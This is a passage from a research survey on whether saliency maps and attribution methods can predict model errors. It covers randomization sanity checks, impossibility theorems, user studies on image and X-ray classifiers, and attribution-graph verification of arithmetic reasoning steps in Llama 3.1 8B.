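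A monitor that used these maps would get little more than a filtered copy of the camera image. SmoothGrad, the method ThirdEye uses, produced substantially different maps when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels. VisualBackProp, which Mohseni and colleagues used, would fail part of the weight test because it ignores the final layers. Randomizing those layers would make the steering angles meaningless but leave the saliency map unchanged.

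### The dispute over the sanity checks

Integrated Gradients was the first disputed case. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent the method, defended it in a note about that paper. They traced the similarity to the paper's analysis, which ignored the signs of the attributions and counted black pixels, which always get an attribution of zero when the baseline is black.

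Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so any two attribution maps of it agree on most pixels. Excluding the black pixels lowered the rank correlation between maps from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the digit by random numbers would give. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation with and without signs, and its results fit this explanation. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, but the signed correlation had dropped to zero almost immediately. The signed attributions therefore depend on the network's weights, even though the visible picture largely reflects the input. A monitor that uses only absolute values may discard much of the information about the network.

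The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may highlight the right pixels. They built tasks in which only part of the image mattered, such as pairs of photographs where the label depended on the espresso, not the baboon. On these tasks, the Guided Backprop maps of trained and random networks differed clearly, and the trained network's Guided Backprop and plain gradient maps both highlighted the relevant object. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that methods may pass the test too easily for it to distinguish between them.

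A more serious problem is that pure noise gets an excellent score. Many versions of the test compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. For two maps $A$ and $B$, part of its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this favours gradients, which are noisy.

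They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers filter out the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. In their own test, they replaced patches of the image with blurred ones and measured how well the map predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomization test. But this test also has a weakness, because the altered images can be unlike anything in the training data.

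In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the randomization test. One version averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison, which narrowed the gaps between attribution methods. Another randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. No attribution method did best across all their datasets and networks.

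The result of a randomization test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between a map after randomization and the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomization test but leaves out SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues.

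A large change in attributions under randomization is therefore weak evidence that they are faithful. Little or no change is stronger evidence against the method, provided the randomization altered the network's outputs and the task would not cause a random network's attributions to highlight the same object.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small text networks by hand so that the correct attribution was known. One task was to detect certain pairs of letters in order, with gaps allowed. In "aacb", the answer depends on both a's and the b, but not the c. Two networks solved the task perfectly in different ways, but the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the c or missed an a. Each of the five attribution methods tested gave some wrong heatmaps. Hao deliberately saturated the networks, so the methods may do better on ordinary trained networks.

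### The impossibility theorem

Compare the earlier function $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ with $f(x) = x$, using a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives

$$\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 (3 - 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$$

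At the input, however, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. Raising $x$ to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and reduces $g$ to 0.88. Someone who knows only that the attribution is 1 cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. The plain gradient differs between $f$ and $g$ because it measures the slope at the input.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem has three main conditions:

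- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must include models that behave in the ways under comparison near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.
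- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of detecting a fall among all the models that fall, and specificity the lowest chance of correctly accepting a rise among all the models that rise. For any decision rule based only on the attribution,

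$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away so that the attribution takes any chosen value. The same attribution can therefore occur with two different behaviours near the input.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but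 all the methods did about as well as guessing on images.

The image tests covered single pixels, which rarely have much effect on their own. A monitor usually combines the values in a whole map, so these results do not show that the map is uninformative.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the criticism to plain gradients. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. A gradient at one point is not informative if we know only that the function is differentiable, because the function could turn sharply just beyond that point. It becomes informative if we also know that the function's slopes and curvature are small. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

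### Why an unfaithful map can still predict errors

The impossibility theorem concerns what a person can deduce from an attribution when the model could be almost any function. A failure predictor works with one particular model and can learn from labeled examples. It only needs errors to be more common with some attributions than with others.

Suppose a hospital's classifier gets 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays wrong. An old scanner produced 100 of the images, which are blurry and have the date printed in a corner. The classifier is wrong on 30 of these and on 20 of the other 900. Its early layers respond to any sharp edge, so an edge-like saliency map highlights the date, but the date has no effect on its later layers. A monitor trained on these maps learns to flag an image whenever that corner of the map is bright. It catches 30 of the 50 errors (60% recall) and flags 70 of the 950 correct outputs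 (a false alarm rate of about 7%).

The monitor works even though the map is unfaithful. But an engineer who believed the map would conclude that the date was confusing the classifier and crop it out of the images. The alarms would then stop, but the 30 errors would remain because the blur causes them. A software update that moved the date to another corner could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

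Ye and Durrett's experiment on question answering shows that attributions can predict errors whether or not they meet a strict standard of faithfulness. SHAP values improved their error predictor, although SHAP is one of the methods that the theorem covers. The two results do not conflict, because the experiment masked whole words and the theorem assumes continuous features. The patterns that the predictor learned from deliberately misleading passages did not carry over to more natural questions. Faithful attributions might not have prevented this, because the causes of error can change from one dataset to another.

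Conversely, a perfectly faithful attribution can be useless for predicting errors. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, which describes the model exactly but is the same for every input, so a monitor that used only the gradient would have an AUROC of 0.5. In driving, ThirdEye uses an attribution method that responds to the network's training, but it still did worse than SelfOracle in bad weather when Grewal and colleagues re-tested both.

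Sensitivity to the weights matters more when the monitor is meant to detect faults in the network itself. If the maps do not depend on the weights, a healthy network and a damaged one produce the same map for the same image. The monitor may still learn which images the network tends to get wrong, but a black-box monitor could learn that from the images themselves.

One way to check the source of a monitor's performance is to recompute the attribution maps with random network weights and train a new monitor on them to predict the original network's errors. If the new monitor does as well as the old one, the useful information came from the images or the network's architecture, not from the weights the network had learned.

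An operator can also use labelled failures to choose between attribution methods that disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The operator can measure which method's explanations best predict errors on new data without deciding which explanation is right.

### Querying the model directly

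Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model about it. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, for example, we can change the feature at random several times and see whether the output moves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in the output that matters, $\delta$ the range over which the feature varies, and $L$ a limit on how fast the output can change. With $n$ queries, this test never reports a dependence that does not exist, and its chance of finding one that does is at least

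$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance. The number also rises with $L$, which is often unknown for a large network. If $L$ were 100, even the single feature would require about 575 queries for a 90% chance.

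Based on the times Grewal and colleagues measured, five queries to a small steering network should take about 2.5 milliseconds on a CPU, which is fast enough to use while driving. A test with 20,000 queries would take about 10 seconds, which is too slow for driving. That delay could be acceptable for an X-ray that waits an hour for a radiologist, although a larger network would take longer. If a commercial language model is billed per query, 20,000 queries per answer would rarely be affordable.

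These queries show how the model behaves but not whether its output is correct. A classifier can respond to the right part of an X-ray and still give the wrong diagnosis. Failure prediction therefore requires measuring how well a monitor catches known errors, and using attributions only if they improve that result.

Direct queries are most practical before the monitor goes into use, when they can test the apparent reason for its alarms. In the hospital example, the engineer could erase the date from the 100 images and run the classifier again, which takes 100 queries. The diagnoses would not change, which would show that the date did not cause the errors.

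## Can people spot a model's errors by reading its saliency maps?

People are usually poor at spotting a model's errors from its saliency maps. In controlled studies, maps helped people learn simple rules that a model follows, such as telling wolves from huskies by the background. The maps helped much less when people judged whether a particular prediction was right, and some explanations made people more willing to accept wrong predictions.

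### Judging one prediction at a time

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the map. Participants rejected 33% of the wrong predictions (their recall) and 28% of the correct ones (their false alarm rate), which is little better than rejecting predictions at random. With ImageNet photographs, recall was 45% and the false alarm rate was 29%.

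In a second task, participants saw four maps of the same bird photograph, one for each of four possible species, and picked the species they thought was correct. They picked correctly 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked instead to pick the species the model had chosen, they were right 54% of the time even on its errors. The maps helped participants somewhat in identifying the model's answer, but not in judging whether it was correct.

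Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But every participant saw an explanation, so people might have accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions even without one.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared users who saw heatmaps with users who did not. All 320 lay users saw a photograph and the classifier's label and confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a network that highlights the most prominent object and has no connection to the classifier. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which it had also labelled incorrectly.

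| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the pixels that best support the label) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the separate network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. On dog breeds, every group did worse than that, and extremal perturbation and the similar images each lowered accuracy significantly. On adversarial photographs of dogs, explanations tended to make users accept the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often highlighted a broad part of the dog's body without picking out any feature that distinguishes breeds.

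Heatmaps seem more useful when the test resembles ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed their results without the adversarial images, weighting the rest by how often easy and hard cases occur. On ImageNet, an automatic monitor that accepted a label whenever the confidence passed a threshold was right about 81% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence were right 85% of the time, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 89%. But users shown any of the three kinds of heatmap beat the monitor by about six to eight points, even when the heatmap was unrelated to the classifier. Information about the classifier's reasoning therefore cannot explain most of the gain. Users of the unrelated heatmap rejected labels more often than other users, which may account for some of their success.

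On dog breeds, the automatic monitor was right 81% of the time and beat users whether or not they saw heatmaps. Most lay users know too little about dog breeds to correct the classifier. Expertise in machine learning may not help much. Five researchers who used Grad-CAM on ImageNet scored 68%, about what they would have scored by rejecting every label, while six who saw similar training images scored 77%. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

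### Learning how a model behaves

Maps have done better at teaching people how a model generally behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed participants 15 images with the model's prediction for each, in three rounds of five. After each round, participants predicted the model's output on seven new images without maps. About 240 people took part in each of three tasks. The table shows their accuracy after the last round. The unrelated maps in the table highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

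| Task | No maps | Unrelated maps | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 63% | 61% | 84% (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 79% | 80% | 86% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59% | 49% | 63% (gradient times input) |

The husky and wolf model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the examples, so participants who recognised the animals but missed this rule would have scored about 50%. Those who learned the rule could predict that the model would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The unrelated maps did not help, so the improvement came from information about the model. This is the best evidence that maps can help people anticipate errors.

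The fox task tested whether maps help people understand the failures of a standard ImageNet classifier, and no method was significantly better than having no maps. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their shape, size or colour. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Three tasks is a small sample, but the dog breeds in the study by Nguyen and colleagues fit the same explanation. Colin and colleagues also found that an attribution method's score on a standard test of faithfulness did not predict how much the method helped people.

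*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps often had no effect or made people perform worse. When people had to predict the model's output or accuracy, or find its biases, the maps usually helped only where the model was wrong, if they helped at all. When people had to classify the image themselves with the model's help, any benefit was usually limited to cases where the model was right. Doctors and factory inspectors mostly do this kind of assisted classification, in which maps have rarely helped people catch errors. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference.

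### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Saliency maps owe much of their reputation to cases where people used them to discover that a model was accurate for the wrong reason. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, trained a classifier on a biased set of wolf and husky photographs. According to Colin and colleagues, people who saw explanations of its predictions were better at detecting that it relied on the background. But Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the biased data themselves, and snow in the background is easy to recognise as the problem once a map highlights it.

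In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the person reading the maps does not know what to look for. They gave the training images of one class a cue, which was either a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check that the model had learned to use the cue, they added it to other images. They counted a model as relying on the cue if this moved more than 85% of those images into that class, and as normal if the share was below 10% for every cue.

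An ideal map for a model that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely plain gradient maps matched this ideal for images with the tag, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical:

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

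The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a highlighted tag would give an engineer little reason to conclude that the model was at fault. On dog breeds, the maps matched the ideal slightly better for the model that ignored the tag. Every attribution method did poorly at showing that the model relied on the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, since an engineer who doesn't suspect a problem might look only at such images. On the hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backprop, so the problem would be easy to miss. With plain gradients the similarity was only 0.37, a visible difference that could in principle serve as a warning. However, an engineer seldom has a normal model for comparison, and Woerl and colleagues found that normal networks also produce different maps when they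 start from different random weights. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, but its scores evaluate the methods and don't measure whether a person would notice the difference.

The experiment with people had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants not warned about possible cues, those who saw only predictions gave both the normal and the flawed model a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3. The maps therefore made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model, but did not lead them to reject it, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

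A warning about the cues did not change the SmoothGrad ratings. Only participants who used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, rated the flawed model below the middle of the scale, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an engineer can use a saliency map to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, provided the image contains the cue and the map is for the class associated with it. Erasing the cue and running the model again, as in the earlier hospital example, would be a stronger test.

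### Chest X-rays

Medical software often shows a heatmap next to a diagnosis in the hope that the doctor will notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition as the reference. A separate group of three outlined it again and marked its most representative point. The brightest pixel served as that point for each heatmap.

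Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the radiologists' point, and its overlap with the outline was 27% lower than theirs. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower, and it generally did worse on abnormalities that were small or irregularly shaped. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' on two conditions, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

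Saporta and colleagues' results do not show whether the maps can predict errors, because their main comparison includes only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the condition. Predicting errors also requires knowing how often the maps highlight the wrong place when the model's finding is wrong. Suppose a doctor rejects a finding whenever the map highlights the wrong place, and this happens for 40% of correct findings. If it also happens for 90% of wrong findings, the doctor catches most of the errors but rejects many correct findings too. If it happens for only 40% of wrong findings, the map does not help the doctor tell wrong findings from correct ones.

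Poor localization suggests that this rule would raise many false alarms. The model detected support devices such as tubes very well (AUROC 0.97), but the brightest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of correct detections, so the doctor would reject the other 64%. Saporta and colleagues point out that the localization score is equally poor whether the model uses the wrong part of the image or uses the right part and the saliency method misrepresents it.

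Chapagai and colleagues tested error prediction without human readers. They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. For their convolutional network, correct and wrong findings scored about the same. As a predictor of whether a positive finding was correct, the score had an AUROC of 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence margin had a higher AUROC at all three sites. They explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive.

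The relation between the maps and the errors also changed between hospitals. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the same level of confidence, while in Hanoi they were more often correct. An error detector built at the training hospital from both the maps and confidence therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. A radiologist could notice details that the concentration score ignores, such as whether the highlighted spot looks like a tumour or a rib.

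Experiments with clinicians have not found a clear benefit from the maps themselves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

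In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students on X-rays of arms and hands, with feedback from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants first judged each image without feedback, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the model's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but it did not help when the model was wrong, or help students when the patient had an abnormality. Because participants always judged the images without feedback first, some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

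### Trust in wrong answers

People like explanations even when they gain little from them. Participants in the *HIVE* studies would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and they required the largest margin for high-risk uses. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of a monitor. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map made them trust a classification, but a high rating is desirable only if the classification is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

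The newest experiments mostly use written explanations instead of heatmaps. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed a model's advice more often when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Much of the extra reliance came from cases where the advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling good advice from bad. This was an exploratory analysis, so the result needs replication.

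The effect varies by task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on one task, adding an explanation to the prediction raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. People recovered from the model's errors least often with written explanations and most often with predicted probabilities, although the differences were not statistically significant. On another task, explanations gave the best results for both correct and incorrect predictions.

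A flaw in an explanation can warn people, but only if they notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into a model's written reasoning. Participants who spotted an error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot.

Flawed explanations can also cause false alarms. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that first detect named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to classify the image. When the model listed a wrong concept, users sometimes rejected a correct classification. When users could correct the concepts, these mistakes had almost no effect on accuracy.

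## Can attributions detect errors in language models?

Attributions can help detect errors in small language models when a classifier has learned from labelled errors on the same kind of task. The best result is on arithmetic, where Zhao and colleagues separated wrong reasoning steps from correct ones far better with attribution graphs than with output probabilities. However, most alarms would still be false if the classifier had to catch nearly every error, and the study has no comparison with a monitor that only reads the text. Most of the later studies, on code and retrieved documents, also lack this comparison.

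### From a reasoning step to an attribution graph

Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), checks a model's chain of thought, the worked solution that the model writes before its final answer, one step at a time. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a small network known as an MLP then processes each token separately. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. CRV therefore replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that learns to produce nearly the same output from the same input while using only a few of its features at a time. For an input $x$, the active features $f$ and the output $\hat m$ are

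$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation turns the 4,096 numbers in $x$ into 131,072 possible features, and TopK keeps the 128 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second equation rebuilds the MLP's output from those 128. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as multiplication. An error node holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

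CRV then builds a graph of the computation at the last token of the step. The nodes are the tokens so far, the active features, the error nodes and up to ten likely next tokens. In the notation of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, which extends the method to computer code, the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = a_i\, v_{\text{in},j}^{\top}\, J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}$$

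Here $a_i$ is the activation of node $i$, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction in which node $i$ changes the model's internal vector, and $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction node $j$ responds to. $J_{ij}$ describes how the layers between the two nodes pass the change along. The calculation treats attention patterns as fixed so that contributions from different nodes add. If a multiplication feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of some next token, the edge from the feature to that logit has weight 1.2.

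A full graph can contain thousands of features, so CRV keeps only the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%. It then summarises the graph in three groups of numbers. The first describes the whole graph by the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output probabilities. The second describes the nodes, including how active and influential they are and how many are in each layer. The third describes the topology, such as how densely the nodes are connected and how long the path is from an input token to the output.

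Finally, a classifier that combines many small decision trees learns from labelled steps to turn these numbers into an error score. Its input includes neither the text of the step nor the meaning of any feature.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The test used three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions built from "True" and "False", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and mathematical word problems from GSM8K. For the first two, a program and a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) each labelled the steps as right or wrong, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps where the two labels agreed. Only the larger model labelled the GSM8K steps. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether to count later steps as right or wrong.

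The table gives the AUROC for each task. The probes use the model's average activations during the step.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best score from output probabilities | Better of two probes | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.544 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.560 | 0.702 |

CRV outperforms the baselines on all three tasks, but its classifiers transfer poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.570 on GSM8K, below the 0.626 of the energy baseline, which needs no training. Of the six transfers between tasks, only arithmetic to Boolean logic beat the best baseline (0.616 against 0.588). Two had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones.

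A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K, about the same as classifiers trained on each task alone, but only 0.652 on Boolean logic. One classifier can therefore cover several tasks if its training data includes them. Chatbot users can ask for anything, so an operator could not collect labelled errors for every task in advance.

### How many alarms would be real

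To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In the test data, about 12 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. CRV would flag about 11 of those and 366 correct steps, so one in 33 flagged steps would be an actual error, compared with one in 83 if every step were flagged. Someone would still have to check more than a third of the steps. If 1% of steps were wrong instead of 1.2%, one in 40 flagged steps would be an error.

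On GSM8K, the same recall requires flagging 80% of the correct steps. At that threshold, one alarm in 13 is a real error, compared with one in 15 if every step is flagged, so the monitor is almost useless. A stricter threshold improves precision but misses more errors. Precision averaged over recall levels was 29% on arithmetic and 14% on GSM8K. A random forest trained on the same graph features reached 44% on arithmetic, so the choice of classifier also matters.

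The error rates depend on how Zhao and colleagues filtered the data. They generated 10,000 arithmetic problems of each length, and Llama's final answer was right on 94.8% of problems with three operators, 86.8% with five, 73.1% with seven and 52.8% with ten. That implies about 9,250 wrong answers, and nearly all of those solutions should contain a first wrong step. But only 1.2% of the 155,434 steps in the final dataset, or about 1,900, are wrong. The filter therefore seems to have removed around four in five of the errors. Zhao and colleagues note that it was more likely to remove ambiguous wrong steps than correct steps. Errors would be more common in real use, which would raise precision, but many would be the ambiguous kind that the filter removed.

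### Did the graph make the difference?

Since the graph summary includes the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy, CRV might owe some of its performance to gray-box information. Zhao and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by removing one group of numbers at a time:

| Numbers available to the classifier | AUROC | Correct steps flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.925 | 37% |
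| Without overall statistics | 0.896 | 45% |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 49% |
| Without topology | 0.909 | 39% |

Without the overall statistics, which contain both output measures, the AUROC is still well above the best baseline's 0.765, so output probabilities do not explain most of the gain. The topology contributed least, which is surprising because the method is based on the idea that errors leave distinctive patterns in the graph's structure. Most of the useful information seems to be in how strongly the features are active and how much they influence the output.

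The baselines were also weaker than they could have been. The gray-box scores needed no training, while CRV learned from over 120,000 labelled arithmetic steps. The scores also used the output probabilities at only the last token of each step. If a model writes "7 × 14 = 98" where it should have added, the mistake is in the choice of "7 ×", several tokens before the last. A classifier trained on the probabilities of all the tokens in the step would have been a fairer baseline.

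The probes were trained, but they did worse on arithmetic than several of the untrained scores. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, probes worked best on the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed it. A probe there learns only which tokens appear in the step. CRV's advantage over these probes is therefore weak evidence that attribution graphs are better than activations in general.

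Another possible explanation is length. The total number of active features was among the most predictive measures on GSM8K. Each of the 32 layers has at most 128 active features per token, so this total should rise almost in proportion to the amount of text so far. Longer problems and later steps probably contain more errors, so a monitor could predict some errors just by counting words. Zhao and colleagues found that CRV kept its lead among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so problem length cannot explain everything, but they did not control for a step's position in the solution.

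A further experiment suggests that CRV partly recognises situations in which errors are likely. When it used the graph from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, its AUROC on arithmetic was 0.860. On GSM8K it was 0.703, the same as after the step. The earlier graph cannot contain any trace of the later calculation, so the GSM8K result may have little to do with detecting faulty calculations. The early prediction is still useful, because an operator could stop the model before it makes the mistake.

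The most important omission from the CRV study is a monitor that reads the text. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists three common kinds: language models prompted to judge a solution, outcome reward models that score whole solutions, and process reward models that score each step. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes any of them. Zhao and colleagues explain that existing collections of labelled text are unsuitable for CRV because it needs the internal state of the model that wrote each step. But their dataset contains the text and a label for every step, which is all a process reward model needs.

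Methods that read the text would have a large advantage on these tasks. A calculator can check whether 15 + 7 is 22, and the labels came from a program and a language model that read the steps, with the correct final answer available. Building a graph of the reasoning doesn't require access to the model's internals. *LCoT-GV* (2026) describes a graph for checking long chains of reasoning, in which the nodes are the written steps and the edges are logical relations between them. Models that judge whether one statement follows from another identify these relations.

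Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a tool for developers who want to know why a model fails, not as a practical monitor. They say it requires orders of magnitude more compute than the alternatives.

### Correcting an error by changing one feature

An attribution graph can identify a part of the model to change, which reading the model's text cannot do. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7, and finished with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier's most important inputs showed an unusually high activation in a late layer, which the graph linked to one feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

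In a second case, the model reduced −(5 + (4 × 9)) to −1 − 41 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 instead, which gives the correct answer of −41.

These two cases show that the features influence which operation the model performs, but they are weaker evidence that CRV found the cause of the errors. Suppressing multiplication should help whenever a model multiplies too early, even if the original fault lay elsewhere, such as in how it processed the brackets. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such changes succeed or how often they would spoil a correct step. Because the classifier uses only summary numbers, a person had to work out which feature to change and in which direction.

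### Code and retrieved documents

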